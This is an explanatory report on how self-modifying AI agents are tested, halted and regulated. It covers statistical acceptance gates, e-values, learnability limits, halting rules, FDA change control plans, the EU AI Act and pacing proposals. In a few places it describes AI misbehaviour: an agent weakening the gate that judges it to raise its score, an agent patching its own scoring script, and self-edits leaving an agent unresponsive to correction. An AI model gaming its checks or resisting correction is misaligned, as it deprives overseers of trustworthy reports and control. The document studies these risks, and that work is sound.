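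The Statistical Gödel Machine, designed by Wu and colleagues, tests proposed changes, whatever their source, before a system can adopt them. The owner sets a total error allowance $\delta$, the highest acceptable chance that the run will ever accept a change that is not a real improvement. If test $t$ has an error rate of at most $\delta_t$, the chance of any false acceptance is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots$, so the owner only has to keep this sum at or below $\delta$. This bound holds even though each edit depends on the results of earlier ones, provided every test uses fresh data.

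Wu and colleagues limit the chance of even one false positive because, unlike in an ordinary experiment, the changed system stays in place and later edits build on it.

The gate runs the current version and the proposed one under the same conditions and looks at the differences. One of its tests, Hoeffding's bound, requires only that the differences have fixed limits. For $n$ differences between −1 and 1 with an average of $\bar{x}$, the true gain is at least

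$$\bar{x} - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta_t$. The gate accepts the change if this lower limit is above zero. The bound is very cautious. A gain of 6 points at the 5% level takes about 1,660 tasks, ten times as many as in the earlier calculation, because the bound allows for the possibility that the edit changes the result of every task.

### E-values

Tests of this kind also require the owner to fix the number of tasks in advance. An owner who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake chance for improvement. Checking a standard two-sided test at ten evenly spaced points raises its false positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

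An e-value avoids this problem. It is a number, never negative, that a test computes from the data and that averages at most 1 if the change is not an improvement. One way to get such a number is to bet on the child. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current holdings on each task. If $x_i$ is 1 when the child repairs task $i$, −1 when it breaks it and 0 when nothing changes, the holdings after $n$ tasks are

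$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda x_i).$$

If the edit is useless or harmful, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. Suppose many gamblers bet on useless edits and each stops on reaching 20 units. Their average holdings can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 can ever get there. This is Ville's inequality:

$$P(E_n \ge 1/\delta \text{ for any } n) \le \delta.$$

It covers every moment of the test at once, so the owner can check the evidence after each task, accept the change as soon as the evidence reaches 20, or add more tasks if it hasn't.

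With a stake of 0.2, the child that repaired seven tasks and broke four has an e-value of $1.2^7 \times 0.8^4 = 1.47$, which is very weak evidence. If repairs and breakages continued at the same rates, the e-value would reach 20 after about 390 tasks. The small edit with three repairs and no breakages would need about 270 tasks, and the rewrite with fifteen repairs and twelve breakages about 2,600, although all three changes have the same net gain. With a stake of 0.11, the rewrite would need only about 900, but the owner has to choose the stake before seeing the results it applies to.

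The 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine staked all its evidence on each result. When results can only pass or fail, a single breakage would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. That version also multiplied the evidence from one edit into the next, so strong evidence for a good edit could have carried a useless one past the threshold. The 2026 revision resets the evidence to 1 for every edit.

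### Spending the allowance over five rounds

Suppose the total allowance is 10% and the owner plans five tests. The table compares three ways to divide the allowance. The e-value an edit would have to reach is in brackets.

| Round | Equal shares | Harmonic | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% (50) | 4.4% (23) | 5.0% (20) |
| 2 | 2.0% (50) | 2.2% (46) | 1.7% (60) |
| 3 | 2.0% (50) | 1.5% (69) | 0.8% (120) |
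| 4 | 2.0% (50) | 1.1% (91) | 0.5% (200) |
| 5 | 2.0% (50) | 0.9% (114) | 0.3% (300) |
| Left for later | none | none | 1.7% |

The harmonic schedule makes each round's share proportional to $1/t$. The open-ended schedule gives round $t$ a share of $\delta/(t(t+1))$, and these shares add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds, so the owner doesn't have to decide in advance how long the run will last.

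Wu and colleagues suggest allocating the error budget only to edits that first do well in a quick screening. If only the edits in rounds 2 and 5 reach the full test, the harmonic schedule gives them 2.2% and 0.9% when it counts rounds, or 4.4% and 2.2% when it counts full tests. The screening and the full test must use separate data, because otherwise an edit that passed the screening by luck would be more likely to pass the full test too.

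The 2025 experiment on this idea did not compare the schedules fairly. Wu and colleagues added an artificial gain of 4 points at the full-test stage, which their schedule certified and the ordinary harmonic schedule did not. But their schedule happened to reach a full test in round 1, where both schedules allow the same error, while the harmonic one first reached a full test in round 3. In the revision, they say that their schedule has no general advantage.

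### What the gate refused and accepted

On ImageNet-100, an image-recognition benchmark, one change to the training settings appeared to add 2.9 points when screened with four random seeds. In the full comparison, with twelve seeds and longer training, the changed version scored 72.6% and the current version 76.7%, so the gate rejected the change. On the pole-balancing task, the current version already averaged 493 out of 500. The gate rejected all eight proposals, which averaged 448.

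The acceptances are less convincing. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, from 30 pairs of training runs. In the following rounds, the accepted version scored only 1.4 points above the original. If accuracy can differ by up to 100 points in either direction, certifying a gain of 5.5 points with Hoeffding's bound would take about 1,500 pairs, even using the whole 10% error allowance. In the 2026 revision, the researchers concede that their published bounds do not support two other acceptances, one on an easier image benchmark and one in a spacecraft-landing task. All the proposed changes in these experiments were to training settings, so none tested the gate on an agent that rewrites its own code.

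The revision adds simulations in which the true effect of each edit is known. Each comparison is a win (+1) or a loss (−1), and an edit's gain is its average result. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

| Gain of the best edits | Error rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Real improvements accepted | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 5,960 |
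| 0.25 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 5.0 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 0.3 | 6,737 |

Even when each test was allowed a 5% chance of false acceptance, false acceptances were much rarer than expected over 100 edits, because edits first had to pass a screening and the e-value test's actual error rate is usually below 5%. Almost all the falsely accepted edits were useless rather than harmful. Limiting the total chance of error across all tests prevented most of these errors and blocked few real improvements when improvements were large, but when they were small, it blocked three quarters of the real improvements that the 5%-per-test rule accepted.

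Small improvements become less likely to pass as the run goes on. With at most 512 comparisons, an edit with a gain of 0.10 has a 4.6% chance of passing the tenth full test, and no test with the same error rate could give it more than a 14.6% chance. By the fortieth test, these figures fall to 1.0% and 4.0%. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test uses a limited number of fresh comparisons of this kind, such a gate will accept only finitely many edits, however long the run lasts.

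Requiring a real gain also excludes the logging edit that makes a later repair possible. The owner could instead accept any edit that lowers the score by at most, say, 1 point, but 20 such edits could lower it by 20 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with its parent would limit that drift.

An owner with a fixed test suite can still get fresh data by waiting until each edit is final and then drawing tasks at random from the suite to test it. The guarantee then covers only the agent's score on that suite, which could keep improving without the agent getting better at anything else.

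### Edits that make learning unreliable

A gate that evaluates edits one at a time does not account for how many different things the agent could become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that edits can each look like an improvement but together destroy an agent's ability to learn from data.

Suppose an agent predicts a shop's sales from the temperature and has ten days of records. It starts with a straight line and may add a bend whenever this improves the fit. After eight bends it has a polynomial of degree nine, which can pass exactly through any ten points. The perfect fit is no evidence that the agent can predict tomorrow's sales, since it would have fitted ten random numbers just as well. Ten more days of records would not help, because the agent could add ten more bends.

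For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. The rule "yes above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can give a yes to the lower of two numbers and a no to the higher. Let $G$ be the family of all predictors that the agent could reach through accepted edits. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that every desired accuracy has a sample size that guarantees it, whatever the source of the data, if and only if $G$ has a finite VC dimension.

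The limit has to apply to everything the agent could become, taken together, as a later version of the paper makes explicit. Limiting each possible form of the agent separately is not enough. An agent that can switch among a million very simple predictors can probably find one that fits a small dataset by luck, even though each predictor is inflexible.

The paper's acceptance rule therefore has two parts. The new version must belong to a family with a VC dimension of at most $K$, which the owner fixes beforehand, and its error rate on a separate validation set must satisfy

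$$\hat{R}(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

With high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The old version's measured error may be too high by $\varepsilon$ and the new one's too low by the same amount, so the rule subtracts $2\varepsilon$ from the measured improvement. An accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$.

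More flexible agents need larger gains, because $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation examples. If we ignore a constant factor, then with 10,000 examples, $\delta$ of 5% and $\tau$ of 1 point, an edit must reduce the measured error by 8 points when $K = 10$ and by 21 points when $K = 100$.

The same validation set can serve for any number of edits, since $\varepsilon$ already covers every predictor in the family, but each edit must clear a larger margin. The rule also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If the agent starts with an error rate of 40% and the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 10%, a minimum gain of 1 percentage point allows at most 30 edits. In the paper's small numerical experiments, agents under this rule accepted a few early edits and then stopped changing, while agents without it kept changing and did worse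 on new data.

The formal guarantee is impractical for a coding agent. Even with a limit of 10,000 characters, there are so many possible scaffolds that measuring all of them to within 5 points would take about 11 million tasks. But the theorem covers the worst case, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee and may still learn. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well despite their enormous flexibility. An owner could apply both parts of the rule informally by capping the scaffold's size and requiring a margin of improvement on tests that played no part in the edit.

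An agent that can edit the gate may find that a weaker gate raises its score. Wang and colleagues therefore require the gate to stay fixed or to change only in ways that keep the same limit on flexibility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to human correction. Safety training depends on the agent learning from it, so an agent whose edits have made it unresponsive to new feedback may also be unresponsive to correction.

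### Five reasons to stop

These acceptance rules eventually reject almost every edit, but they do not end the run. The system can go on proposing and testing edits, using as much compute as before. Halting rules differ in what triggers them, and each can stop the run too early or too late.

| Trigger | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | Improvements were still coming | Scores levelled off long before |
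| Flat scores | The next improvement needs a longer wait | Lucky scores keep looking like progress |
| Exhausted error allowance | Good late edits can't get enough evidence | Testing continues though almost nothing can pass |
| Broken constraint | A chance result crosses the limit | The damage is in something nobody measures |
| Human decision | A reviewer objects to a temporary drop | Edits arrive faster than anyone can check them |

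An eight-day run by Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, illustrates the difficulty with flat scores. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another that does AI research tasks. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A rule that ended the run after 20 rewrites without an improvement would have stopped it at step 26, two steps before the third accepted rewrite. The run instead had a fixed number of steps and ended 14 steps after the last improvement, so nobody knows whether another was close.

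The research agent could see public scores while it worked, but the system graded its final solutions on private data so that the agent couldn't tune them to the grade. Since the same grades also decided which agents to keep, Srikanth and colleagues tested three agents from the run on four outside benchmarks. The final agent beat the starting one on all four, and matched or beat a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two benchmarks, so the last 52 steps brought no benefit there.

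AIDE² accepted any rewrite with a higher grade than the best so far, without a confidence test. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can get a worse agent accepted and misdirect the rest of the search. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent had its own rule against choosing lucky solutions, which penalised scores far from the middle of the leading group. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's decisions and found that this rule had never changed a choice.

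The final agent had also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was useful, but it means the agent could still change the scoring code even though the test data was hidden.

### Plateaus with different causes

A flat score can mean that improvement has become impossible or that the search method has stopped working. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that can investigate the cause. The agent searches for better programs and may revise its own search methods between batches of attempts. A run ends after 100 attempts, or earlier if the agent judges the work complete.

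In one task, fitting 26 circles into a square, the agent's best score stayed at 2.6287 for 17 attempts. The agent found that rerunning the best program did not always reproduce its arrangement, because the result depended on how long the program ran. It then began storing the arrangement itself as numbers, and the score rose to 2.6353, so stopping at the earlier score would have been a mistake. In another task, the agent's measurements indicated that the score had reached its limit, and all three competing systems had ended on exactly the same score. Stopping would have been reasonable there, but the agent switched to looking for simpler programs.

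Organon began changing its methods before scores levelled off. Across 21 tasks, it made its first revision after a median of four attempts, and between 2 and 22 revisions per run. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. This is weak evidence that the revisions helped, because nearly all the attempts also came after the first revision. Some revisions were mistakes. On one task, a faulty rule kept the five weakest programs instead of the strongest. The agent noticed and restored a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from it.

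Organon beat the competing systems on all ten tasks of a programming benchmark, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test the same agent with revisions switched off. An agent that decides when it has finished may also stop at a plateau whose cause it has failed to find.

### False alarms and missed damage

A constraint can stop a run that is going well. Suppose the owner halts the example agent whenever it solves fewer than 15 of 50 tasks, and its true success rate is 40%. If the owner draws new tasks for each check, the agent has a 5% chance each time of falling below the limit by luck. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67%. A second test before halting would prevent most of these alarms, but it would delay the halt when the alarm is real. Lowering the limit would also reduce false alarms, but more damage could occur before the rule took effect.

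Constraints on quantities the score doesn't measure can catch harm that would go unnoticed when scores rise. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often the AIDE² agents produced code that looked fast in an isolated test but brought little benefit in real use. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, or from about 21 of 38 cases to 12. The grade didn't reward this improvement, and the rate could just as easily have risen without anyone noticing. Enforcing a limit on the rate would have required separate tests during the run.

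Human reviewers can consider things that no one thought to measure, but only if they understand the agent. Srikanth and colleagues described their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and could not tell which parts mattered. A reviewer who looked only at scores might also stop a line of agents too soon, for instance at one of the two low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

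### The cost of checking

Getting better evidence on whether to accept a change or stop usually requires more tests, and these can use more tokens than the improvements justify. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this with agents that could improve themselves while working through 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks in a fixed order. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, and the "tax" is all the tokens used for it, including those used on changes the agent rejected. The table combines results from two foundation models.

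| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens, billions | Checking as share of self-improvement tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's scaffold, and EvoSkill builds a library of skills. All three test their changes by rerunning the agent on recent tasks. The simple-notes method only revises a short page of advice after every four tasks, based on the failures among them, and never tests the revised advice. It matched or beat the other three in every setting and used about two thirds fewer tokens on average.

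With one of the models, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens on the command-line tasks to retest versions it already had, and 182 million to do the tasks. On the same tasks, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on self-improvement and saved about 1.4 million in task execution compared with an agent that never changed. At that rate, it would need some 36,000 tasks to save as many tokens as it used on self-improvement, although it also solved seven more of the 89 tasks. An owner who expects only a few hundred more tasks would have reason to stop improving such an agent even if its scores were still rising.

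Each method went through the tasks once, in a single order, so the differences in accuracy could partly be chance. The differences in cost are too large to be chance, but they do not show that careful checking is wasteful. The checks in this experiment were expensive, yet each used only the last two or four tasks, which is too few to judge an edit reliably. If an edit makes no difference and both versions of the agent have a 50% chance of passing each task, the edited version still scores higher than its parent on four tasks 36% of the time.

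## Adaptive medical software: changes a government regulator approves in advance

In the systems described so far, whoever ran the search also decided which changes to accept. A medical device manufacturer in the United States cannot decide this alone, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new submission every time the manufacturer retrains it.

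In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, and the tests they must pass, when it first asks the FDA to authorise the device. If the FDA authorises the plan too, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Usually the manufacturer's engineers retrain the software, which is not self-modification, but the FDA will also consider plans that let the software update itself.

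### The law and the three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may approve a plan if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it later.

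Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Section 515C also requires them to compare the new device with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not with one changed under a plan. In evolutionary terms, an updated version cannot be a parent of later devices until the FDA has reviewed it.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. These are recommendations, while the statute is binding. The current version, the FDA's 2025 reissue of the guidance, keeps the same three parts:

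- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often to expect updates. It also states whether the software will install changes automatically and whether they will differ between hospitals. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
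- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

### What still needs a new submission

A manufacturer needs a new submission for a significant change that is missing from the plan, or for a planned change that it makes or tests in a different way. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
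|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Works on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications | No |
| Skin lesion software | Uses images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes, not in the plan |
| Skin lesion software | Patients use it themselves instead of a doctor | Yes, not in the plan |
| Ventilator software | Planned retraining, but with a different standard for the correct answers | Yes, protocol not followed |
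| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Also detects collapsed lungs | Yes, not in the plan |

The lung detector is as accurate as the function the FDA authorised, but it still needs a new submission because the change falls outside the plan.

Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission, and no plan can cover a change to the device's intended use. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

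### Retraining a patient monitor

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a set margin of the original version's.

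The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on 1,000 recorded emergencies that nobody used in development. The new version catches 20 that the original missed, and misses 30 that the original caught, so it detects 89%. The standard error of the difference is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{20+30}}{1000} = 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

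The true loss could plausibly be as large as $1 + 1.96 \times 0.7 = 2.4$ points. That is within the margin, so the new version passes this part of the test. With only 300 recordings and the same proportions, the loss could be as large as 3.5 points, and the new version would fail.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update. It must revise the labelling, inform users and keep a record, but it needs no new submission. If the new version fails either test, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

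If the retrained software passes and the manufacturer finds that it can also predict emergencies, the manufacturer would need to make a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan has no test for predictions.

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the latest version. The comparison with the original stops small losses from adding up over several updates.

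The FDA's approach is weaker at handling repeated attempts, since a manufacturer that tests enough bad versions will probably see one pass by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data, but its guidance, unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, does not set an error allowance for a whole series of updates.

Fibresolve, a real device that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through a similar process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease that it classifies correctly). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

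### Few devices have plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Most of that period came before the FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so the share may rise. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that unidentified barriers exist.

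| Reported in the plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Some of the missing elements may be unpublished, since public summaries can leave out trade secrets. Among plans that described how to notify users, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence.

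These figures don't show how often manufacturers have used their plans or whether patients benefited. Devices that keep learning in use remain rare. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring adaptive medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The scheme has therefore had little testing on software that changes itself.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems in many fields. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements. Systems that keep learning after they reach the market do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

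The Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe these changes. A description such as "The system will improve as it receives new data" would give an assessor almost nothing to test, while a list of exact changes could exclude most of the useful ones. The FDA's guidance is more developed because it links each change to a test and a pass mark.

Medical software in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell software that never changes. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to the regulation. But these plans would cover only changes that manufacturers can foresee when they apply, and manufacturers of innovative devices often can't foresee them.

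### Could a plan cover a self-modifying agent?

A plan would suit an agent with a narrow edit scope. The owner of the example coding agent could allow changes to its file-editing tools but not to its permissions or its foundation model. Each new version would have to solve more fresh tasks than the previous one and score no more than a point below the original in any programming language. A reviewer would then check one plan instead of thousands of edits, which reduces the variety that the regulator has to handle.

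Such a plan could have covered some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes, such as letting the agent display a range of lines or replace a single passage. It would not have covered the later changes that made the agent retry empty answers or choose among several solutions. The owner could have written a plan that allowed any change to the scaffold, but the tests would then have had to detect every kind of harm those changes might cause. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, but it still wants each change to be specific.

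Hyperagents fit even less well, because they also rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. In an FDA plan, that procedure is part of the protocol, so changing it would generally require a new submission. Replacing the foundation model could also require one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

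The strain is smaller if the plan applies only to the version that reaches users. A manufacturer can try anything in its laboratory, including versions that score worse but lead to better ones. The owner of an evolving agent could likewise search freely and submit only the final agent to the tests agreed in advance. But unlike a patient monitor, an agent under development can run commands and write its own successors, so it could do damage before its release. The owner would still need to contain the agents during the search.

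Regulators have not decided how to handle more open-ended medical software. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on devices that use generative AI, which it said may pose risks that other AI-enabled devices do not.

### Waiting periods between models

A regulator could instead control when changes happen, without anyone having to list them. Several proposals in 2026 would slow the use of AI to build better AI. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

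The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. If building a model takes 300 days, a 90-day wait makes each generation 30% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes each generation four times as long. When each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. A company could continue that work with its older models, so the wait would slow it less.

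A waiting period does not limit how much each model may differ from the last. It makes models safer only if someone uses the time to test them and can act on what they find. Ashby's homeostat similarly waited between changes so that the effect of one setting could appear before it tried another.

Some critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

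Others object that the plan is regulatory capture, in which companies benefit by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for the November proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

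The waiting period does not obviously favour the leader, because it delays the company with the strongest model first, and rivals that reach the same level later have to wait just as long. The objection has more force against audits and resident evaluators, which would take a larger share of a small company's budget. It also has more force against letting the leading companies define "much stronger", since that definition determines who has to wait. Anthropic also chose its own 14-day wait, whereas a device manufacturer needs FDA approval for the tests it proposes before it can rely on them.
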